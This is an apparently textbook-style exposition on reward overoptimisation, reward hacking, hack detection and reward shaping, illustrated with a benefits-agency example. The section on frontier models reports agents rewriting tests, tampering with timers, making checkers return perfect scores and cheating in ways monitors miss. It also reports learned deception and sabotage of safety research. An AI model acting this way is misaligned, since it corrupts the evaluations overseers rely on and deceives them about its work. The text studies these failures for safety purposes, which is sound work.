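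If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the first stretch of the path raises both rewards. The path then reaches a face of the polytope, where some action has become as rare as it can be, and turns to follow the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. After this turn, the true reward may keep rising or start to fall. Each later face forces another turn, after which the true reward may also start to fall.

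A variation on the claims example shows the true objective rising and then falling. Suppose that a C review were worth 40 to the public instead of −60, with A and B still worth 20 and 60. The possible policies form a triangle with one corner for each kind of claim. The fastest way to recover more money is to replace A reviews with C reviews, which gains 80 in money and 20 in public value each time. Once the A reviews run out, the agency is on the edge of the triangle, with 38% of its reviews on B and 62% on C. It can then recover more money only by replacing B reviews with C reviews, which gains 40 in money and loses 20 in public value each time. The average public value rises from 35.6 to 47.6, then falls to 40 when every review is on C. It falls because the agency has no A reviews left to replace, not because the value of any review has changed.

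In this example the proxy's gain per unit of distance halves at the turn. Karwowski and colleagues prove that along the steepest path it can never rise, and they use this to decide when to stop. The designer supplies θ, the largest angle that could plausibly separate the proxy from the true reward. If G is the proxy's steepest possible gain per unit of distance, optimisation from a policy π to the next policy π′ should stop as soon as

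[R(π′) − R(π)] / ‖μ′ − μ‖ < G · sin θ,

where μ and μ′ are the two occupancy measures and the double bars denote the distance between them. In the variation above, the angle is 60 degrees and its sine is about 0.87. The gain after the turn is only half of G, so the agency stops at the edge with a true average of 47.6, the highest on its path.

The rule guards against every true reward within the angle θ, so it can stop optimisation too early. If a C review were worth 70, the true angle would be only 19 degrees. An agency that still allowed for 60 degrees would stop at the same edge, with a true average of 66.2, although continuing would have raised it to 70.

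Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial problems, including grids, trees and random networks of situations, with randomly drawn rewards. Without the rule, the true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of experiments. With the rule it never fell, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of problem. Falls were more severe when the proxy was further from the true reward, and they affected short-sighted agents less. The 19.3% reflects how the researchers drew their rewards, so it isn't an estimate for deployed systems. The guarantee also fails if θ is too small, and estimating θ requires some evidence about the true reward.

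### Fitted curves for language models

Gao and colleagues measured the same downturn in language models. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

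They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* responses and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and let R(*d*) be the gain in gold score over that policy. The fitted curves were

best-of-*n*: R(*d*) = *d* · (*a* − *b* · *d*)

reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d* · (*a* − *b* · log *d*).

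The coefficient *a* describes the initial benefit of optimisation, and *b* describes how quickly that benefit erodes. Both differ between the two methods. They also vary with proxy size for best-of-*n*, but Gao and colleagues could use the same *a* for all proxy sizes in reinforcement learning.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and has height *a*²/(4*b*). For reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b* · log *d* − *b*, so the peak is at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and has height *b* · *d*.

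If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. The gain falls to 0.8 at *d* = 4 and zero at *d* = 5, beyond which the optimised model is worse than the base policy. With the same values, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = 54.6, so coefficients from one method can't be used for the other.

For best-of-*n* the divergence doesn't have to be estimated, since it is

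D = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

If all possible responses are ranked by proxy score and *q* is the fraction that score below a given response, picking the best of *n* multiplies that response's probability by *n* · *q*ⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses picked. The average of log *q* over those responses is −1/*n*, so the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. A divergence of 6.25 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses.

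Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000 (about 6 nats), before they ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The curve predicted the new results well, which makes it more credible than one fitted afterwards, at least within this set-up.

Larger proxy models had a smaller *b*, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to extremal failure. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary responses that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

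The curves are averages over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, although the proxy rated it much higher than the sponge. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer, the sponge. The gold model stands in for the true objective in this experiment, but it scores some answers oddly, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up can't capture the gap between the gold model's labels and what people want.

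Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, although reinforcement learning's gold score peaked somewhat higher. KL divergence is therefore a good measure of optimisation pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing methods.

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a measurably higher gold score. Training settled at a smaller divergence, much as it would with early stopping. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, so it is weak evidence against penalties in general.

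Their reinforcement learning curve also implies that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons *k* times during optimisation would add *b* · *d* · log *k* to the final score. This assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round, which they did not test.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied three methods that adjust a language model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected texts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved away from the base policy. When limits on this divergence were loose, quality often peaked after the models had seen a quarter of the training data. Gao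 and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well.

The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest held up better. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a larger language model overoptimised just as much as a smaller one. One possible reason is that direct methods also use the language model as the reward model, so a larger one is also a better proxy.

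### Best-of-*n* at the benefits agency

The original claims example produces a hump too if the agency uses best-of-*n*. Suppose that its software draws *n* claims in the base policy's proportions and reviews the one expected to recover the most money. It picks a C claim unless all *n* are A or B, which has probability 0.98ⁿ, and it picks an A claim only if all *n* are A, which has probability 0.6ⁿ. The true average is therefore

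U = −60 + 120 · 0.98ⁿ − 40 · 0.6ⁿ.

| Claims drawn (*n*) | Share of reviews going to C | Proxy average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 76.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 8% | 97.9 | 45.5 |
| 10 | 18% | 107.1 | 37.8 |
| 35 | 51% | 120.3 | −0.8 |
| 100 | 87% | 134.7 | −44.1 |

Up to *n* = 4, the software mostly replaces A reviews with B reviews, which helps the public. After that, few A reviews are left to replace, and the harm from the growing number of C reviews outweighs the remaining improvement. The agency sees only the proxy average, which rises in every row.

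The effect on the true objective depends on the path the optimiser takes as well as on the proxy. An optimiser that took the steepest path through the triangle would start by replacing A reviews with C reviews, and the true average would fall from the first step. Best-of-*n* delays the harm because it can only pick from the reviews it draws, and C reviews are rare.

The divergence formula assumes that no two options tie, but the agency has only three kinds of claim, so it overstates the divergence here. At *n* = 4 it gives 0.64 nats, whereas the exact divergence is 0.49. At *n* = 1,000 it gives 5.91, although even a policy that reviews nothing but C has a divergence of only 3.91 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values for finite sets of outputs and also finds that the exact divergence levels off while the formula's value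 keeps growing.

### How far a given amount of data can take a system

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT, supplies one. They prove that the gain in average true reward over the base policy, Δ, obeys

Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2*p*M)}).

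In this model, true reward is normally distributed across possible responses, with standard deviation σ. K is the divergence budget in nats, the furthest the policy may move from the base policy. M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* is the probability that any given response is a candidate answer to a new prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit.

The K term limits the gain in reward however good the data are. If the base policy's responses are unrelated to the rewards, they earn the average reward, and moving the policy by K nats can raise this by at most σ · √(2K). This bound is proportional to Gao and colleagues' *d*, which matches the early, rising part of their curves. The other term limits the gain however far the policy moves. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2*p*M are candidates for a given prompt. The data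 carry no information about other responses, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2*p*M. If rewards are normally distributed, the best exceeds the average by at most about σ · √(2 log(2*p*M)).

With *p* = 0.01, an invented value, 300,000 comparisons give a logarithm of 8.7 and a maximum gain of 4.2 standard deviations. With 600 comparisons, the logarithm is 2.6 and the maximum gain is 2.3, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the possible gain. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget K should grow in step with log(*p*M), which means that doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one gives the system more room to exploit the proxy's errors without raising the maximum gain.

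The advice gives a rate of growth more than a specific setting. Nobody can determine *p* directly from a dataset, and the gain that Aouad and colleagues prove attainable is somewhat below the maximum. The theorem puts an upper limit on how much true reward a system can gain but doesn't predict that the reward will fall, so developers still need measurements to find out what happens beyond a sensible budget.

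In the experiment, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-*n* to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

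The evidence for √(log M) specifically is weaker than the evidence for very slow growth. A curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy, and fit slightly better than √(log M) when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. For the two larger proxies, trained on noiseless labels, √(log M) fit significantly better. The labels again came from a model, and the researchers only selected or reweighted the language model's responses, without retraining it. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training as the next tests. They also located each peak with the gold score, which a developer with only a proxy doesn't have.

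### When an imperfect proxy causes no fall

The true reward did not fall in about four in five of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, or for four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies as the networks grew. In Riverraid, one of those four proxies rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points. Except in some agents that exploited a simulator bug, the skills that raised the proxy reward also raised the true reward.

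Random (regressional) error does not necessarily reduce true value either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows this for a system optimised under a KL penalty. If the error is independent of true value, very large errors and values are both rare enough ("light-tailed"), and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. If very large errors are much more common, some policies earn an enormous proxy reward while being no better than the base policy. The gain in true value then disappears, but true value does not fall below that of the base policy.

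In other models with large errors, stronger optimisation can do harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a benign case, where selecting harder on the proxy keeps helping, from a weak case, where it becomes useless, and a strong case, where it lowers the true score. Which case applies depends on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) includes a calculation in which the proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.99, yet narrowing the selection beyond about the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive.

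Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two openly available reward models, and most of the distributions looked light-tailed. If Gao and colleagues' proxies were similar, rare huge errors probably don't explain the fall in their gold scores. More likely, the scores fell because the errors depended on the responses. Kwa and colleagues also think that independence fails in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes its largest errors on the answers that optimisation will favour.

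The agency's proxy has the same fault. It overstates public value most for C reviews, which also have the highest proxy score. If it overstated their value by only 40, as it does for A and B reviews, a C review would be worth 100 to the public, and more intensive searching by the software would do no harm.

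## Systems that exploit or alter their own evaluator

In the language-model experiments on overoptimisation, the evaluator stayed fixed and the system could influence only the text being scored. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code may have more options, because the tests that score its work are often files on the same computer. It can look for gaps in the tests and sometimes change the tests themselves.

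### A bad score, a mistaken evaluator and an altered one

The term "reward hacking" covers three kinds of behaviour. A system may score well on a measure that the evaluator applies correctly but that the designers specified badly. It may exploit an error that makes the evaluator give some outputs more credit than they deserve under the evaluator's own standard. Or it may change the evaluator or the information that reaches it, which is called *reward tampering*.

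*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two early examples. A simulated boat circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race, because of a fault in the score. A simulated claw hovered in front of a ball, and a human observer mistook this for grabbing it. A better score would have helped with the boat, and a second camera might have helped with the claw. Neither change would protect a test file that the agent can edit, because that requires access controls.

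The table gives typical cases for different evaluators, including the benefits agency's.

| Evaluator | Badly written score | Error in the evaluator | Altered evaluator or inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite for code | The tests ignore memory use | A program passes by storing the answers to the test questions | The agent rewrites a test |
| Reward model | Its training data rewards charm and ignores accuracy | It overrates long answers | The agent changes the stored scores |
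| Model acting as judge | Its instructions leave out accuracy | It mistakes familiar vocabulary for sound reasoning | The agent edits the log that the judge reads |
| Agency statistic | It counts money recovered and ignores harm | It counts some repayments twice | Staff change the recorded amounts |

The boundaries depend on what the designers meant to measure. A program that passes its tests by storing the answers exploits an error in the tests if the designers wanted it to work on any input, but if they asked only for a program that passes those tests, the request was at fault. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, makes a simpler distinction between systems that game a training signal and systems that break the intended constraints of their training environment.

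### Compression, amplification and mutual adaptation

In their April 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues try to explain all these cases together. Their Proxy Compression Hypothesis is that reward hacking comes from three interacting processes.

The first process compresses a goal into a score. Let *z* be everything that people care about in an output, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. The true reward is some function *f*(*z*), but the evaluator computes *C*(*z*), which discards information, so very different outputs can get the same score. For example, a checker that scores only the final answer gives full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated argument that ends with the right number.

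What *C* discards depends on the evaluator. A reward model trained on human comparisons reduces varied opinions to one number, and may give too much weight to an authoritative tone that raters often liked. A model acting as judge adds its own blind spots. Tests and answer-checkers can be exact about what they check, but they don't check how the system reached its result.

Optimisation then amplifies the problem by moving the system towards whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to produce. Suppose a model writes a valid proof in 2% of attempts and a convincing fabrication in 8%, and the checker accepts both. Training reinforces every accepted answer. If training preserves this ratio and continues until the checker accepts every attempt, the score rises from 10% to 100%, with valid proofs making up 20% of attempts and fabrications 80%.

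In the third process, mutual adaptation, developers revise the evaluator in response to the system, and the system then adapts to the new evaluator. Wang and colleagues argue that the system and evaluator often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Rogero describes a related loop at OpenAI, where a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention these creatures, and OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune new models, which also mentioned them.

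The survey also sorts exploits into four levels: surface features such as length, shortcuts such as fabricated reasoning, manipulation of the evaluator, and changes to the surrounding tools, logs or tests. It predicts that systems will move up these levels as they become more capable.

This is a useful way to organise known results, but Wang and colleagues go too far when they call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimising under such limits. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a single number can rank the options for a particular task well. Compression does harm when it loses something that matters and the optimiser can find outputs that score higher because of the loss.

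### Exploitation without any training

None of this requires changing the model's weights. Wahi compares three ways feedback can change a system's output. Developers can train the weights, select among several outputs as in best-of-*n*, or revise a stored prompt (instructions, examples or notes that the model receives with each new task). The benefits agency's best-of-*n* software caused its harm through selection, without any learning.

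Wahi describes a prompt exploit in a production system whose tasks included finding defects. A revised prompt made the model use vocabulary that a judge favoured. The share of its explanations that passed the judge's check rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real (precision) stayed the same. The evidence is a single author's report, which cites his own earlier account of the system. It gives reason to believe that such exploits happen, but does not show how often.

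A stored prompt can spread an exploit to every later task, whereas an exploit found by selection may affect only one answer. However, people can read a prompt, compare it with earlier versions and restore an old one. Because a one-line instruction can change behaviour a great deal, reading the prompt may not be enough, and limiting the number of edits does not limit how much behaviour can change.

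Wahi's numerical example suggests that none of the three methods is always safest. It has five possible outputs with known true values, and the base policy's average true reward is 0.31. One flawed evaluator overrates two poor outputs that together make up 4% of what the base policy produces. The other overrates a worthless output that makes up half of what the base policy produces. The example models training and prompt revision with simple formulas and uses ordinary best-of-*n* for selection. At the strongest setting of each method, the average true reward is as follows.

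| Evaluator's main error | Training | Selection | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates two rare outputs | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Overrates the most common output | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

With the rare error, all three methods improve on the base policy at first. Training later loses most of its gain, and selection ends up well below the base policy. The formula for prompts keeps most of its gain because it is too restricted to concentrate on the rarest output. The restriction does not help when the error concerns something the system already does half the time. These results come from five invented outputs rather than language models, but they rule out a universal ranking of the three methods.

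### Cheating by frontier models

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which contains some of the clearest evidence from real models and is mostly about OpenAI's o3. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in all 21 runs. The hacks included tampering with a timer and making a checker return a perfect score.

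The difference may have arisen because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. Those tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

METR then tried different instructions on the task that o3 had always hacked. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to hack.

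| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help medical researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The gap between 80% and 70% is only two runs and could easily be chance. The table is much better evidence that asking does not solve the problem.

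Ignorance of the user's wishes does not explain every case. After o3 planned one of its hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did fit the user's intention. METR knew of only one comparable hack by the people who attempted its tasks, even though they were paid to score well. METR interprets the models' behaviour as a habit from training, because the models received no reward for their scores in these tests.

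METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated often enough to make the estimate unreliable, because the result depended on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

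| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Each way of handling the cheating runs has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of existing models. OpenAI had supplied those scores and had the right to review the post, though METR reports that the review did not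 change its conclusions.

Whether more capable models hack more often is unclear. Rogero lists comparisons in which they generally did, with exceptions for one developer's models, and another in which they hacked less often. Task difficulty complicates the question, because some models that behave well on standard tasks start hacking on harder versions.

### What else a model learns from hacking

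In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of models that learned to cheat on coding tasks of the kind the company uses in production training. According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat sharply increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research, though none of these was part of the training tasks.

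Anthropic tried to stop the bad behaviour from spreading with further training on human feedback. This removed it from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so an evaluation limited to chats would have missed what remained.

*Inoculation prompting* worked better. During training, developers tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that hacks is then following its instructions, so the reward no longer reinforces disobedience. Developers can also see which training tasks are open to exploitation. But the method leaves the faulty evaluators in place, and nobody fully understands why it works. Later research found gaps in it, and Anthropic's researchers recommend it only alongside other defences.

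Rogero writes for an institute that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and the overview is a second-hand account. However, it reports mixed results for inoculation prompting and for the effect of capability, which suggests that Rogero did not simply select the most alarming findings. The Anthropic result still comes from particular models and training tasks, so it cannot establish that every small exploit leads to sabotage.

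### How well detectors work

The simplest way to detect hacks is to look for scores that are too good. METR inspected unusually high-scoring runs by hand, and separately asked a language model to flag suspicious runs. In a set of runs by an older Claude model, both methods found the same two hacks, the language model alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more. If the two methods miss hacks independently, the usual estimate of the total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than the five found. The true number would be higher if some hacks are hard for both methods to spot.

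*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents six detectors for reward hacking in games and simulated robots. One raises an alarm when the correlation between proxy and true reward falls more than 0.5 below its expected value. Others check for implausible scores, unusual sequences of actions or interference with the code that computes the reward. On 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, the detectors found 81.7% of the hacks, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. Some detectors need the true reward, which developers seldom have outside simulations. Shihab and colleagues also used the labelled episodes to choose the alarm thresholds, so the accuracy may be lower elsewhere.

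Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network to convert the record of each run by an agent working at a computer terminal into 128 numbers, so that similar kinds of run had similar numbers. A simple classifier then used these numbers to separate hacks from other runs. On 690 runs from tasks not used in training, it caught 83% of hacks and wrongly flagged 5% of other runs. A large language model acting as judge caught 71% of hacks at the same false-alarm rate, at a far higher estimated cost.

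The small detector relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed that text and left only commands and their results, the detector caught 8.5% of hacks. A version trained without the reasoning caught 23%. All the hacks came from agents told to hack, and unprompted hacks may look different.

Even a detector with the best of these rates can produce mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. METR found hacks in about 0.7% of runs on HCAST. If the detector performed equally well on similar tasks, in 10,000 runs it would catch 58 of 70 hacks and wrongly flag about 497 runs without hacks, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct. With hacks in 30% of runs, as on RE-Bench, almost nine alarms in ten would be correct. A detector that works well on a test with many hacks may therefore need a good deal of human checking in ordinary use.

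Developers can also test the evaluator before any system trains on it. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 tasks in which agents repair faulty software. Each evaluator had to accept a known good repair and reject a run in which the agent did nothing. Other agents then tried to cheat, and the researchers closed the gaps this exposed. The final evaluator checks that the service works under continued traffic, then restarts it or triggers the fault again to check that the repair lasts.

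Fu and colleagues cite evidence that such stress tests are needed. In one study, 7.8% of proposed fixes on a popular coding benchmark were counted as correct even though they failed the developers' own tests. In another, agents bypassed the evaluator in 10.2% of runs. Fu and colleagues give no error rate for the stress test itself.

A stress test that finds no successful attacks has limited value when optimisation pressure is high. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the success rate per attack could still be about 1%, because at that rate all 300 would fail about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A training run with 100,000 attempts could then include about 1,000 successes, and training would reinforce each of them.

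### Why a repair invites the next exploit

Suppose honest work earns a score of 0.6, and three exploits earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7. A system that maximises its score uses the exploit worth 1.0. If the developers fix that one, the system moves to the one worth 0.9, and after another fix, to the one worth 0.7. Honest work becomes the best option only after the third fix, and only if no other exploit scores above 0.6. The developers don't see the system use the lower-scoring exploits while a higher-scoring one is available.

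Rogero reports real cases of this kind. When the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions that let agents find existing answers, the agents tried other commands. At OpenAI, models in training misused an internal system for more than two months before a crash revealed the misuse. The company removed the models' access, fixed the faults and continued training, but within days the models found another way to use the system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests. Rogero interprets the attack as an apparent attempt to cheat on an evaluation.

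Penalising detected hacks has a different weakness, which is that it still rewards the hacks the detector misses. Suppose that honest attempts earn one point 40% of the time, while a hack earns one point unless the detector catches it. If the detector catches 83% of hacks, a hack earns 0.17 on average and training favours honest work. But if hacks without written reasoning escape detection more than nine times in ten, as they did in Belenky and colleagues' test, they earn about 0.92 on average and training favours them instead. METR cites experiments at OpenAI in which training against a task exploit sometimes led models to cheat in ways harder for the monitor to detect.

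METR suggests using a detected hack to correct the scoring function instead of punishing the model. A correction removes the reward for every use of that exploit, including uses the detector missed. An imperfect correction can still help, and the sources Rogero reviews generally agree that tests which are harder to exploit reduce hacking.

Detected hacks may fall because the model has become more honest or because it has become better at avoiding detection. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly obvious, and wrote that it might worry more about a later model that showed far fewer. Wahi recommends evidence that the optimiser cannot influence. One form is a set of test cases that the system and the people tuning it never see. Another is a deliberately impossible case whose stored answer is wrong, so a system that gives that answer has probably gained access to the stored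 answers. The hidden cases also need a different evaluator, because one that favours certain vocabulary will favour it on new cases too.

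## Changing the reward signal: shaping, capping and repair

Developers can try to improve a scoring function by adding bonuses to it, flattening its highest values, combining it with other scores or fitting a correction to people's judgements. Each method addresses only some of the errors in a proxy.

### Bonuses for progress

A system learns slowly when its reward is rare or comes late. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated robot on a 25-cell grid with dirt in only four cells. Random exploration seldom led to a reward, so the robot had little to learn from. *Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards for progress. The system trains on the original reward plus these additions, but its designers still judge it by the original reward.

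A badly chosen bonus can give an agent more reward than completing the task does. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught a simulated bicycle to balance and then ride to a goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of an early failure in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They had rewarded riding towards the goal without penalising riding away from it, and the bicycle rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres.

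The same thing can happen in an office. Suppose the benefits agency's software takes each case through three stages (open, documented and closed) and earns a bonus of 5 for each forward step, with no penalty for reopening a case. Each time it reopens a closed case and takes it through both steps again, it earns another 10. A hundred such cycles on one case would earn 1,000 without helping anyone.

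### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

The slides present a 1999 paper of the same name that solved this problem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which can express how close the situation is to the goal. The bonus for moving from *s* to the next situation *s*′ is

F(*s*, *s*′) = γ · Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

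where γ is the discount factor. Let the potentials of open, documented and closed be 0, 5 and 10, and let γ = 1. The two forward steps still earn 5 each, but reopening a closed case now costs 10, so the full cycle pays nothing.

The proof that this works in general takes one line. Add up the discounted bonuses over a run of T steps:

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁)] + … = γᵀ · Φ(end) − Φ(start).

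All the potentials cancel except the first and the last. In an endless run with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the last term shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(start), which is the same for every policy that begins in the same situation. The bonuses therefore lower every policy's total by the same amount and do not change the policies' ranking. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that this holds however the environment responds to the system's actions.

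Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, against looser statements of the theorem, that single steps within a cycle can still earn reward. With γ = 0.9, the forward steps earn 4.5 and 4, and reopening has a reward of −10. Over the cycle, the discounted rewards sum to 4.5 + 3.6 − 8.1 = 0.

Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of bonus for moving between situations can make a worse policy score highest in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the environment. They traced some well-known shaping failures to bonuses without the potential form.

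According to Bahrpeyma's review, for a simple learner that keeps a table of estimates, training with the bonus is equivalent to setting the initial estimate for each situation to Φ(*s*) and then training without the bonus, provided that the learner chooses actions by comparing estimates within a situation. The potential is thus a first guess at what each situation is worth, which experience then corrects. There is much less theory about when the guess speeds up learning than about when it is harmless.

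Designers may also change the potentials during training, as long as leaving a state subtracts exactly the amount that was added on entering it. If a manager raises the potential of "documented" from 5 to 8 while a case is at that stage, the next step must still subtract 5.

### What happens when a case ends

When a run ends, no later step subtracts the potential of its final state. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) shows how this leftover term can change the best policy, because it depends on where the run ended. Suppose a case can end either closed, with a potential of 10, or referred to another office, with a potential of 0. If the original reward is 12 for closing and 18 for referring, referral is better. With γ = 1 and a starting potential of 0, shaping raises the total for closing to 22 and leaves referral at 18, so the software closes cases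 that it should refer.

The remedy is to set the potential of every final situation to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same condition. With a final potential of zero, the last step from documented to closed adds 0 − 5 = −5 to the reward, which cancels the bonus for documenting the case. In the reopening example, "closed" could keep its potential of 10 because a closed case was not final.

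### A wrong proxy stays wrong

Shaping that meets the theorem's conditions preserves the best policy for the designer's original reward. If that reward is a bad proxy, shaping helps the system reach a bad policy sooner.

In Osei's robot example, the true reward counted units of dirt delivered to a bin, but the proxy counted cells that a cheap sensor did not register as dirty, so the robot could raise the proxy reward by covering dirt with a rug. Osei added a potential-based bonus that depended on the distance to the next piece of dirt or the bin. After 500 training episodes, the final policy covered two patches of dirt and delivered none, earning a proxy reward of 23 out of a possible 24 and a true reward of 0. Osei's remedy was a fixed penalty for concealment, a simple relative of a constraint. Osei tested only one layout, but one is enough to show that correct shaping does not prevent reward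 hacking. Similarly, if the benefits agency rewarded progress through each review using perfectly chosen potentials, the policy with the highest reward would still give every review to C claimants.

### Capping high scores

Another approach changes how much the system gains from very high scores. This makes sense if the proxy is reliable at ordinary scores but unreliable at very high ones, as in the claims example. Suppose the agency caps the reward for money recovered at 100 per review, so that B and C reviews earn the same reward. If the software divides its reviews between tied kinds in their base-policy proportions, B gets 95% and C gets 5%, and the true average is 54 instead of −60.

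The outcome depends heavily on the level of the cap. With a cap of 120, C still earns the most and gets every review. With a cap of 50, all three kinds tie and the agency returns to its base policy, with a true average of 33.6. To choose a good cap, the designers need to know roughly where the proxy stops being reliable.

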